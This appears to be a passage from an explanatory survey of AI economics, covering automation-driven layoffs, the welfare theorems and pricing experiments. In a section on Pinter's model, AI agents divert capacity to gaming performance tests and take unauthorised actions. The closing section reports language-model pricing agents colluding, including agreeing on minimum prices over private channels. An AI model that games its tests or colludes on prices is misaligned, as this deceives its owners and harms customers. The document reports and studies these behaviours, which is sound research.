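Whether firms would welcome the tax depends on how the government uses the revenue. At 35% automation, each firm pays 0.110 per task position. If the government keeps the money, each firm ends up 0.049 worse off than without AI and would prefer the race. If the government returns all of it to the firms, each gains 0.061, and workers also benefit because fewer of them lose their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the revenue on displaced workers or on retraining. If the government paid it directly to displaced workers, they would spend half of it in the industry, so the tax could fall to about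 0.22. Workers' income per task position would then be 0.78, compared with 0.53 in the race, but firms would gain only about 0.006. So the tax can leave both sides better off, but a government that gave all the revenue to workers should expect firms to lobby against the tax, even though it would protect them from the race.

The tax office would also have to measure how much each firm had automated, and a country that acted alone might drive the work abroad. According to the survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the older debate about taxing robots largely concerned whether tax systems favour machines over workers, and how to replace revenue as wages shrink. A tax meant to change how much firms automate has a different aim, and could succeed even if it raised very little revenue.

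### Falling prices

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, firms sell everything they produce, even though the paper opens with the prospect of firms automating their way to "boundless productivity and zero demand". Output is the same whether people or machines do the work, and the price drops until customers buy all of it. If outside customers again spend 1 for every task position, the price is 1.50 with no automation and 1.27 when firms automate 66.5% of tasks. The workers' share of the products falls from 33% to 21%, and the outside customers get the rest while spending the same amount as before.

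Part of what the firms lose is therefore a gain for those customers, which the model leaves out. Workers and owners would both do better at 35% automation, but the outside customers would do worse because they would pay 1.38 instead of 1.27. An agreement among the firms to limit automation would look much like a cartel to them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a version of this problem when they discuss more productive AI, noting that they measure welfare in money, which understates what people can buy when prices fall.

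Many economists think stories of an AI collapse leave out falling prices. The investment research firm Citrini described a scenario in which layoffs cut spending, weak spending causes more layoffs, and unemployment reaches 10% by 2028. Citrini called this a loop with "no natural brake". In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Albrecht (2026) replied that prices are the brake, since cheaper services leave customers with more to spend on other things.

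The Layoff Trap model appeared a few days later and partly supports each side. Automation stops at 66.5% no matter how many people the other firms dismiss, so there is no spiral. But falling prices don't prevent the excess automation, because it is through those falling prices that one firm's layoffs hurt the others.

### Where the savings go

Albrecht's other main objection is that every dollar of output is a dollar of income for somebody. Money that a firm saves on wages goes to its owners, who spend or invest it. The companies building data centres are investing hundreds of billions of dollars.

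Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that if owners spent half of their profits in the industry, as workers do with their wages, firms would automate 63.6% of tasks instead of 66.5%. The effect is small because little of the saved wages reaches the owners. At that level of automation, the last task a firm automates costs 0.94 to integrate and run, against a wage of 1. In the model, that 0.94 disappears, but in a real economy it is income for AI companies, technicians and power stations, and some of it would return as spending.

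The same question applies to modeling a single industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas regard this as a cautious simplification, because layoffs in one industry cut spending in all the others. But spending by owners and suppliers also reaches other industries. Counting only the first effect can't show that the problem would be larger in the economy as a whole.

### Wages and new jobs

If layoffs push wages down, automation saves less and firms have less reason to do it. In the example, wages would have to drop from 1 to 0.31, barely above the cost of the AI, before all ten firms stopped automating. Workers would then keep their jobs, but at less than a third of their original pay.

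Re-employment matters more, because the gap disappears when displaced workers recover all their lost income (η = 1). If they moved to better-paid work, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume a low η because people who lost jobs in past layoffs usually suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. Albrecht expects cheaper services to create demand for new kinds of work, and argues that people would have something to sell even if AI were better at everything. Suppose AI is 100 times as good as a person at coding and 10 times as good at in-person care. To provide the care that a person gives in one hour, the AI gives up coding that would take a person ten hours. The person gives up only one hour of coding, so it makes sense to leave the care to people. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show what the carers would earn, and Albrecht grants that wages may fall.

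Speed matters too, since people need time to find or train for other work. Anil Kashyap, an economist quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, thought Citrini described large organisations changing far faster than they can. If Kashyap is right, new jobs have longer to appear. The model has only one period, so it can't show the difference between losing half the jobs in two years and losing them in thirty.

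### A trap that firms could leave together

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) model a different kind of trap by changing the choice firms face. Their firms are local service businesses, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI already. A firm can keep its full team of specialists, whose salaries it has to pay even in bad months, or replace much of the team with AI that it pays for by the job. Clients value the team's work more, so a firm with a full team keeps more of each dollar it takes in.

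Suppose a firm's full team costs 1, and replacing 60% of it saves 0.60 but leaves the firm with 25 cents less from each dollar of sales. In a town where every firm has kept its team, each sells 2.50. A firm that automated would lose 0.625 in margin to save 0.60, so none does. In a town where every firm has automated, residents have lost 0.60 in wages per firm. If they used to spend 60% of that locally, each firm's sales are down to 2.14. Rehiring its specialists would cost a firm 0.60 and add only 0.535 in margin, so no firm wants them back. Firms in the first town are more profitable, but those in the second would have to rehire together to match them.

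Talking to each other might help firms here, because each would keep its team if it expected the others to do the same. Banerjee and Wang propose a temporary charge that automated firms pay directly to firms with teams. The charge can end once the teams have recovered, because firms will then keep them without it. Carmakers in California and China that sell too few electric cars already make similar payments by buying credits from those that sell more.

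But the trap arises only under fairly specific conditions. With these numbers, both outcomes can last only if AI would replace between about 54% and 62.5% of the team. Outside that range, a firm's choice doesn't depend on what other firms do. It keeps its specialists below the range and automates above it, as in the Layoff Trap. Banerjee and Wang find that flexible wages make the range narrower. Local ownership of the firms doesn't remove it, because the fees for AI still leave the town. Their model also leaves the objection about prices unanswered, because it assumes a fixed price for a service of given quality.

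### What a central bank could do

Total spending falls only if income moves to people who spend a smaller share of it and no other spending makes up the difference. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) study when this happens in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In their model, workers spend all they earn, while owners of capital save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Wages adjust slowly. In their numerical example, AI raises capital's share of national income from 40% to 43% and increases what the economy could produce by 10%.

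If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, output falls by 7% instead of rising by 10%. In the model, spending settles at the level that keeps capital's total income the same, so when capital's share rises from 40% to 43%, output falls to 40/43 of its old level. Workers then get 57% of a smaller total instead of 60% of the old one, and lose almost 12% of their income. Many firms end up selling less, although each automated to sell more. Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity".

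The same technology produces a boom if the central bank adjusts interest rates to keep everyone who wants a job employed. Workers' consumption drops at first but eventually rises to about 4.5% above its starting level. This is roughly why the economist Noah Smith was calm about the Citrini scenario. His Noahpinion post *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* calls an AI crash unlikely and adds that governments know how to deal with one.

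Fornaro and Wolf are less sure that interest rates would be enough. Early on, firms need fewer workers, so real wages must fall to keep everyone employed. Employers seldom cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise instead, and the central bank has to tolerate inflation. Later, weak consumption may require an interest rate below zero, which central banks can't easily set. Fornaro and Wolf would therefore also subsidise employment or cut taxes on labour, at the expense of the owners of capital. This makes workers cheaper to hire and gives money to people who will spend it. The economists stress that they are not predicting a slump, or even saying it is the most likely outcome.

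The Layoff Trap proposes slowing automation, while Fornaro and Wolf would let it continue and use policy to support spending. Much of the disagreement comes from what each model assumes about AI. In the basic Layoff Trap model, AI does the same work at lower cost. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, AI makes the economy a tenth more productive, so slowing automation to protect demand would lose a large gain.

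### How far incomes would have to shift

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas calculates how far output could fall if nobody responded. In his example, output starts at 100 and workers receive 60% of it. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, while owners spend 20 cents. AI then cuts the workers' share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Output falls to about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

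For output to fall, wages must collapse and the people with money must also run out of things they want. In the example, the part of spending that doesn't depend on income grows only from 38 to 40 when prices fall. If it doubled, output would hold steady. Owners could invest their savings instead, but to keep output at 100, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half. Imas concludes that weak demand could slow growth but probably wouldn't reverse it, because people keep finding new things to want, the change would be gradual, and governments would step in.

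Too little saving can also do harm. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers save for retirement out of their wages, and those savings pay for machines and buildings. Longer-lasting software first raises national income by 7.8%. Then wages fall, people save less, and income ends up 4.2% below its starting level. If people save a much larger share of their wages, the same technology leaves them permanently better off. The two models imply nearly opposite policies, one giving money to people who will spend it and the other to people who will save it. Imas would give every citizen a share in a national investment fund, which might help somewhat with both spending and saving.

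*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) presents a model in which people can lose from automation even though prices adjust freely and demand never runs short. Household consumption falls in a scenario where AI replaces much low-skilled work, makes it harder for workers to move up, and wears out existing equipment, while its profits go to few owners. Consumption rises in a scenario with faster productivity growth and broader ownership. Bayraktar's rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between the two. However, he chose the bad scenario as a stress test, and assuming instead that AI helps low-skilled workers move up is enough to raise consumption substantially.

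## When efficient markets leave people out

In the Layoff Trap, workers and owners both lose because each firm ignores the sales that its layoffs cost other firms, and a tax could correct that. But even in an economy where every harm has a price, every firm takes that price into account, and everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one, people could still end up with very little. Under the first welfare theorem, that outcome would still be efficient.

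### A hundred units of land

Imagine a region with 100 units of land, all of which landlords rent to the highest bidders. Each year, residents spend 60 on land for homes and food, and automated firms spend 40 on land for data centres and solar panels. Then the firms become far more productive and can afford to spend 540, while people's wages stay the same.

| | People spend | Firms spend | Price per unit | People's land | Firms' land |
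|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| After | 60 | 540 | 6 | 10 | 90 |

People earn as much as before, and nobody has lost a job or broken a contract, but people have only a sixth of the land. No further trade could help both sides, because a firm would want at least 6 to give up a unit and no tenant would pay more than that for another one. If people can house and feed themselves on 8 units, they are cramped, but their disempowerment is only relative. It becomes absolute if they need 20, because some of them will then go hungry.

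### What the first welfare theorem leaves open

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which everyone buys the best they can afford and supply equals demand. According to the first welfare theorem, every such equilibrium is Pareto efficient if certain conditions hold. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) lists the usual ones. There must be a market for everything that matters to people, no buyer or seller can be large enough to move prices, and nobody can affect others in ways that have no price. People must also know what they want and always want a little more of something.

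To prove this, suppose some other arrangement made one person better off and nobody worse off. That person would already have bought the better bundle if they could afford it, so it must cost more than they have. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have afforded something better. Together, the new bundles would therefore cost more than the value of everything the economy can produce, which is impossible.

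The proof starts from what each person can afford and doesn't depend on whether that is enough to survive. A person who can afford nothing has no effect on prices.

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed around three million people, happened without an exceptional shortage of food. By his estimate, Bengal had more grain in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending raised incomes in Calcutta, the price of rice rose several-fold, and farm labourers' wages lagged far behind. Sen used the word "entitlement" for everything a person can legally obtain with what they own, including their labour. The labourers' entitlement collapsed while rice was still on sale. Some historians think the harvest was worse than Sen believed, but even in a real shortage, who goes hungry depends largely on what people can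 pay.

Textbook models usually exclude famine by assuming that everybody could survive without trading, for instance by farming their own land. In 1995 Jeffrey Coles and Peter Hammond dropped this assumption. They showed that a competitive equilibrium can still exist and be Pareto efficient when some people in it do not survive. Feeding them would take food from somebody else, who would then be worse off.

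The theorem requires a market for everything, including insurance against your skills becoming worthless. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, imagine people buying this insurance before they know whether they will be workers or inventors. When AI arrives, the winners compensate the losers under the contracts they signed, and everybody gains. No such market exists. It is hard to write a contract about something that nobody has invented yet, inventors know more about the risk than workers do, and people would have had to buy the insurance generations ago to get it cheaply. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore argue that a government that compensates displaced workers is doing what the missing market would have done, and that people who oppose this in the name of free markets have misunderstood what an ideal free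 market would do.

### Wages when machines can do all the work

In the land example, wages stay the same while rents rise. Economists disagree about whether wages would hold up even that well. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk published on the website LessWrong, attributes two centuries of rising living standards to the scarcity of human labour. Machines and technology grew much faster than the number of workers, so each worker became more valuable. If machines could do everything workers do, labour would no longer be scarce.

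Korinek and Stiglitz analyse a machine that is a perfect substitute for a worker. At first, each additional machine lowers wages and raises the income of people who own older kinds of capital. In the long run, firms can build as much labour as they like, so growth depends on something nobody can make more of, such as land. All the gains from progress then go to the owners of that resource. If a person's work becomes worth less than the cost of staying alive, that person can't live on a market wage. In the most speculative part of their paper, machines or enhanced humans with superhuman intelligence take a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary people below subsistence.

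An economy of AI agents might not need people even as customers. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, treats humans and machines alike as entities that use resources and supply services, and finds that an economy of machines alone is feasible. Scott Alexander gives a similar example, in which two firms trade steel for mining robots. The fact that such an economy is feasible in a model is no reason to expect one.

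Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less alarming conclusion about wages from equally radical assumptions. He assumes that a finite amount of computing power, or compute, can eventually do any kind of work, and the supply of compute grows without limit. AI then takes over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or advancing science. People may keep other jobs, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, but employers won't pay them more than the compute to do the same work would cost.

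Suppose there are 100 workers, and one unit of compute can do the work of one worker, producing output worth 1. Workers then earn 1 each. With 100 units of compute, total output is 200 and workers get half. With 9,900 units, total output is 10,000 and the labour share is only 1%, and it keeps falling as compute grows. Each worker still earns 1, because compute is still scarce enough that employing people to save it is worthwhile.

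Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AI. He imagines a representative group of workers moving to a zone without AI, where they could produce as people did in the past and earn the old wage. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, but a competitive economy already produces as much as it can.

### What the disagreement turns on

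The proof works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. In the land example, people would need 60 units of land to live as they used to. Those units now cost 360, and people have 60 to spend. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails here, because people in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for land. He gives two reasons not to worry too much. AI should help expand the supply of land and energy, and even if it doesn't, wages and rents together would still rise. He writes that "we own these other factors just as we own labor."

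He is right about the total in the example, since rents go up from 100 to 600. But everyone owns their own labour, while many people own no land, so a rise in the total does not help a tenant. His point about supply is stronger. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, also expect AI to save resources as well as labour. How much this would help depends on whether firms use less land or produce more with the same amount.

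Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that Restrepo compares full automation with none. Today's workers already have computers and machines that make them more productive, so further automation could hurt them even if it left them better off than workers in an economy without any. Thompson and his colleagues cite evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. Restrepo's own model includes a similar loss. If compute is plentiful and software is the obstacle, a skill that AI can't yet copy may earn a large premium, which disappears as soon as AI learns the last task. Thompson and his colleagues also doubt that workers would keep receiving the full value of what they produce if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

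Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe wages as the result of a race between automation and investment in capital. While automation is slow, speeding it up makes wages grow faster because the whole economy grows faster. Beyond a certain speed, faster automation slows wage growth because investment can't keep up. Beyond a second threshold, wages settle at a fixed level and labour's share of income goes to zero.

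A single job that machines can't do might be enough to keep people from being left out. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy that needs some physical task only people can perform. If that work accounts for 20% of the value of output, workers keep receiving 20% however large the economy becomes, and their wages rise with it. This result relies on a standard but restrictive formula (Cobb–Douglas), in which each kind of work keeps a constant share of income. With other formulas, the share can change.

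| Model | What remains scarce | Wages in the long run | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Stiglitz | Land or another fixed resource | May fall below the cost of living | Gains go to owners of the fixed resource |
| Restrepo | Compute and human skill | In total, no lower than before AI | Falls to zero |
| Korinek and Suh, fast automation | Neither labour nor capital | Stop growing | Falls to zero |
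| *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* | An essential task only people can do | Rise with output | Stays positive |

These models show that much depends on whether some essential work will always need people and whether land, energy or materials will become the limit on growth, but none of them gives a probability.

### What ownership changes

If people had owned their 60 units of land from the start, the firms' new wealth would have made those people richer. They could have kept every unit while the firms bid the price of the other 40 up to 13.50 each, or they could have sold a few units and lived off the proceeds.

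Partial ownership also helps. Suppose people receive a fraction of all the rent in the region, because they own part of the land or because the government taxes rents and gives them the money. They spend this income on land, the firms still spend 540, and the remaining landlords use no land themselves.

| Share of rents that people receive | Price per unit | People's land |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 10 |
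| 10% | 6.67 | 19 |
| 25% | 8.00 | 32.5 |
| 50% | 12.00 | 55 |

Taxing a tenth of the rents and giving the money to people nearly doubles the land they can afford. Getting them back to the original 60 units takes about 56% of the rents. Korinek and Stiglitz consider such a tax unusually harmless, because a landlord who pays it can't respond by producing less land. Restrepo suggests treating compute similarly, as a public resource whose returns go to everybody. Compute is less suitable for this than land, because companies have to build it and would build less if they kept less of the return.

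Every row in the table is Pareto efficient, including the first. This illustrates the second welfare theorem. Under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing what people own and then leaving the rest to the market. The most important condition is convexity, which roughly means that people prefer mixtures to extremes and that production has no large economies of scale. Economists often use the theorem to separate the question of how to make the economy productive from that of how to share the results. A market that leaves people with 10 units is then the result of a political choice about ownership, even if people have forgotten that choice.

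In practice redistribution has costs, and Korinek and Stiglitz note that if these costs are high enough, compensating the losers may be impossible. It then makes sense for workers to oppose the technology. Korinek and Stiglitz think a sensible combination of taxes, patent rules and other laws could probably avoid this, but they warn that innovators may use their growing wealth and political influence to resist redistribution.

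### Changing the theorems for autonomous AI

In both theorems, everything is either a person, who wants things, or an object, which doesn't. An AI agent that shops for its owner fits neither category well, because it makes the choices but its owner benefits or suffers from them. Perrier restates the first theorem for economies that contain such systems and sorts the systems into four kinds. A tool does only what its technology determines, while a delegate chooses on somebody's behalf. The other two kinds count in their own right, one because it acts as an independent decision-maker and the other because it may be conscious.

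In Perrier's version, a competitive equilibrium is efficient if seven conditions hold:

1. Everyone knows before trading starts whose welfare counts.
2. Rights that affect people's freedom to choose have a price, an owner or legal protection.
3. Each delegate wants what its principal wants, or the cost of the difference enters the principal's budget in a way that corrects the delegate's choices.
4. Nobody can manipulate another's beliefs or preferences without paying for it or facing regulation.
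5. Buyers can verify where a product comes from, how good it is and who is liable for it.
6. Nobody is large enough to influence prices.
7. Those whose welfare counts always want a little more of something that has a price.

The original proof then works almost unchanged. Perrier adds a limit on how much an owner can lose by relying on a flawed agent. If the agent never misjudges the value of a purchase by more than 5, the owner loses at most 10. The worst case is an agent that overrates what it buys by 5 and underrates the best alternative by 5.

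When the fourth condition fails, low prices can be misleading. A company might sell a service cheaply while using it to change what its customers want. The fifth fails if AI can forge certificates so well that real and fake goods sell for the same price. Perrier admits that these are familiar market failures, and the case for a new theorem is that AI could make them much more common. The theorem gives little help in fixing them. The third condition, for instance, more or less assumes that agents can already be made to buy what their owners would want.

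Because of the first condition, the definition of efficiency can't settle how much land people should have until somebody decides whose welfare counts. If the firms in the land example have human shareholders, taking land from the firms hurts those people, so leaving the tenants with 10 units is efficient. If the firms have no owners, accumulate land that never benefits anyone, and don't count themselves, giving the tenants more land harms nobody, so the same outcome is inefficient. It becomes efficient again if the law recognises the firms as independent agents whose welfare matters.

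A companion paper, also called *Post-AGI Economies (Perrier, 2026)*, examines the second theorem and again finds seven conditions. Several concern the time between a transfer and the purchase it is meant to support. Suppose the government gives tenants enough money to rent 60 units, but before they sign a lease, a persuasive AI system changes what they want and they spend the money on something else. Money also can't make up for the loss of some rights, so the law has to protect those directly. If AI systems count as recipients, one that copies itself adds recipients after the government has fixed the budget. Officials also have to be able to check that transfers had the intended result, which is hard if AI systems are more capable than the institutions overseeing them.

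Perrier shows that the standard proof needs these conditions, but does not show that redistribution fails without them. A government that misses its exact target may still leave people much better off than doing nothing would. Without the conditions, though, equity and efficiency are harder to separate, because cash alone may not be enough.

### Can prices keep AI agents in line?

Delegates that pursue something other than their owners' goals violate the third of Perrier's conditions for the first theorem. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether market prices could restrain them. In the model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. A software company's agent, for example, can use its capacity to write good software or divert some to passing performance tests in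 ways that don't help the company. The agent values both the company's profit and its own test score. The owner knows this but can't directly control how the agent uses the capacity.

If all the agents divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want to hire fewer people. Wages fall until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to productive work. Pinter calls this price discipline. It works only because the agents care somewhat about profit, and it leaves workers with lower wages.

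A shared risk can weaken this discipline. Pinter assumes that diverted capacity makes a disaster more likely, such as an agent's unauthorised actions damaging systems that many firms use. A disaster destroys part of everyone's income but doesn't lower the agents' test scores. When agents expect a disaster, profit seems less worth pursuing, so they divert more capacity and make the disaster more likely. This can produce several equilibria in the same economy. With one set of Pinter's illustrative numbers, in which a disaster destroys 99% of output, there are three:

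| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Output if there is no disaster (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 0.99 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.92 |
| 87% | 99% | 0.66 |

The rows differ only in what the agents expect of each other. Each agent diverts little of its capacity if it expects the others to divert little, and most of it if it expects them to divert most of theirs. The middle row is unstable because a small change in expectations would move the agents towards one of the other rows.

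Firms may also install too much AI, because each firm accounts for its own agent's behaviour but ignores how its investment affects wages and the shared risk. In one example, the market installs 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people. With two industries, firms may instead install too little. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The software companies' agents then go back to useful work. In Pinter's two-industry example, a small charge on AI capacity in one industry makes people better off, while the same charge in the other makes them worse off. Nobody has the data a regulator would need to tell which industry to charge.

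Checking the agents' work more closely doesn't always help. When every firm checks more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes productive work less attractive to the agents and undoes part of the benefit. In the model, shifting some spending from new capacity to checking works better because it reduces diversion and risk without reducing useful output.

For a rough sense of scale, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to estimate the model's main parameters for a population of 10,000 software firms. Their central estimates lead to a single equilibrium in which agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and the yearly chance of a disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The shared risk adds almost nothing to diversion. But two of the 36 scenarios the models proposed have disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%. These estimates are AI systems' opinions about AI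 systems, and Pinter points out that low diversion was mostly assumed from the start. The estimates show which numbers researchers would need to measure.

The model also gives little information about who gets left out, because its households both own the firms and supply the labour. In one comparison, Pinter reduces the share of tasks that need people from 65% to 55%. Useful AI work becomes more rewarding, so agents divert 6.6% of their capacity instead of 11.4%, and output rises by 5%, but wages fall by 11%. Pinter's households get that money back as dividends, but a worker who owned no shares would be poorer.

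## Experiments in which algorithms and language models set prices

Many real markets don't meet the conditions of the first welfare theorem because they have only a few sellers, who would all earn more if none of them undercut the others. Human managers usually form cartels by talking to each other, and competition law mostly targets such agreements. Since about 2020, researchers have been testing whether pricing software can keep prices high as a cartel would, without being told to collude and often without any communication.

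### The pricing game

Most of these experiments use the same simulated market or a close relative of it. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each round both choose a price at the same moment, and a formula then splits the customers between them. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm's share of the customers is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

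The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 sets how different the products are, and a smaller number would make more customers follow a small difference in price. With 100 customers, the formula gives these results:

| | Prices | Units sold | Profits | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive prices | 1.47 and 1.47 | 47 and 47 | 22 and 22 | 6 |
| Monopoly prices | 1.93 and 1.93 | 36 and 36 | 34 and 34 | 27 |
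| One firm undercuts | 1.66 and 1.93 | 62 and 22 | 41 and 20 | 16 |

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly price is what one owner of both firms would charge. A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one. The monopoly price isn't stable in a single round, because a firm that cuts its price to 1.66 earns 41 instead of 34.

High prices can last over many rounds if there is enforcement, meaning a response that makes undercutting unprofitable. Suppose a price cut makes the rival go back to 1.47 for good. The firm that cut its price gains 7 once and loses 11 in every later round, so undercutting is profitable only if the firm values the next round's profit at less than about 39% of this round's. Economists call keeping prices high in this way tacit collusion if the firms have made no agreement.

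Researchers usually report results on an index of profit, which is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. If both firms charge 1.70, halfway between the two benchmark prices, each earns 30.4 and the index is (30.4 − 22.3)/(33.7 − 22.3) = 0.71. The index falls when prices rise above the monopoly level, because too many customers leave, so a low index can mean that prices are either very low or extremely high.

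### Learning by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had pairs of programs play this game using Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method. Each program chooses among 15 prices and remembers what both firms charged in the last round, so it can face 225 situations. For every price in every situation, it stores an estimate of the profit that price will bring now and later. After each round, it moves the estimate for the price it just charged part of the way towards the profit it earned plus 95% of the highest estimate for the new situation. It chooses prices at random at first and experiments less over time.

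Across a wide range of settings, the average index ended up between 0.70 and 0.90. If both firms charged the same steady price, an index of 0.85 would mean a price of about 1.77, a fifth above the competitive price. When one program undercut its rival, the rival responded with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to their old prices. Programs that gave little weight to future profits or had no memory of past prices stayed much closer to competitive pricing, which fits the idea that the threat of this punishment kept prices high. The increase over competitive levels was smaller with three or four firms but still substantial.

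The main practical objection is that the programs learn slowly. At typical settings they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 19 months at one price change a minute. Calvano and colleagues note that prices start rising much earlier, but a firm would still have to let its software charge customers nearly random prices for a long time.

### High prices without threats

Calvano and colleagues stress that high prices alone don't prove collusion. They point to an earlier study in which programs that had no memory, and so could not punish rivals, held back output even more than programs that could.

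A small example shows how this can happen. Two sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make. In each round, one customer buys from the cheaper seller, or picks at random if the prices are equal. Over eight rounds, both sellers charge 8 in one round, 4 in one, 2 in two and 1 in four. The customers pay 20 in total, so each seller expects to get 10. Each seller then checks whether a single fixed price would have earned more. A price just under 8 would have won one sale, just under 4 two sales, just under 2 four sales, and just under 1 all eight. Each would have earned about 8, which is less than 10. A program that learns only by comparing its results with fixed prices would have no reason to change, even though customers pay 2.50 on average for a product that costs nothing to make.

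A more careful program would also calculate what would have happened if it had charged slightly less each time it charged 8. It would have won the sale for certain instead of half the time, so it would start to undercut. Theorists have proved that in this kind of market, where the cheapest seller makes every sale, programs that pass the stricter test end up pricing close to cost. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) explain in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the looser test leaves room for high prices.

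In practice, most programs still compete. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning methods in all 28 combinations for ten million rounds, and prices ended near cost in 25 of the 28 markets. The clearest exception was UCB, a method that always tries the price that could plausibly earn the most. When both sellers used it, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed, even though UCB learns only from its own profits and not from the rival's price. This is probably because the two copies try the same prices at the same time, so neither learns what undercutting would earn.

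### Language models take over the pricing

A language model can set prices without first being trained on the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 play the pricing game in runs of 300 rounds. Each round, the model received its cost, the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention retaliation or cooperation, and the model was not told that its competitor was a computer.

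The researchers tested two wordings, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability, and the other stated that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, the models given the first wording also correctly answered that low prices sell more. A manager could easily write either version without expecting it to affect what customers pay.

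To find a cause, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans for the phrase "price war". It appeared in 239 of about 88,000 sentences, and nearly all of those 239 were about avoiding a price war. The researchers then returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with one of these sentences, and had the agent choose its price again. The new price was substantially higher. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

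Agents can easily make explicit pricing agreements when they can communicate. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with the same costs played a pricing game. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by round 3, and one agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, three sellers who could exchange messages also negotiated price floors in eight-round auctions.

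Anthropic's agents also matched each other's prices to the penny when they had no private channel and could see only a public list of prices. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because Anthropic doesn't report how high the prices were. Fierce competition between sellers of the same goods can also lead to identical prices, just above cost. Copies of one model may also make the same choices without coordinating. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave the same name to a branch of their code.

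How a firm connects the model to its market can matter as much as the model itself. Bichler and colleagues compared two kinds of agent in their winner-takes-all market, where even a slightly lower price captures every customer. Agents that read the full history of both firms' prices and chose a new price each round kept prices high. Other agents received only a summary and, every 25 rounds, chose a set of probabilities from which a program drew the prices. When two agents of this second kind competed, their prices drifted down towards cost. An auditor who checked only the instructions and the model's name would miss this difference.

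### More sellers, and different ones

Real competitors rarely use identical software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether high prices survive when sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before it answers, and told some agents to care about long-run profit and others only about the short run. The percentages are price increases over the competitive level:

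| Sellers | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on the rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

The way the increase was measured may partly explain the odd-looking jump at three sellers. In the standard game, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 46% above it with three, so prices have more room to rise with three. With four and five sellers, the agents took longer to coordinate or failed to do so at all, as textbook theory predicts.

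*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found different results in markets with four sellers. Lee used cheap models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds without communicating. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. In the last column, 1 means buyers do as well as under competition, and 0 means they do as badly as under a monopoly.

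| Four sellers | Average price | Profit index | Buyers' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
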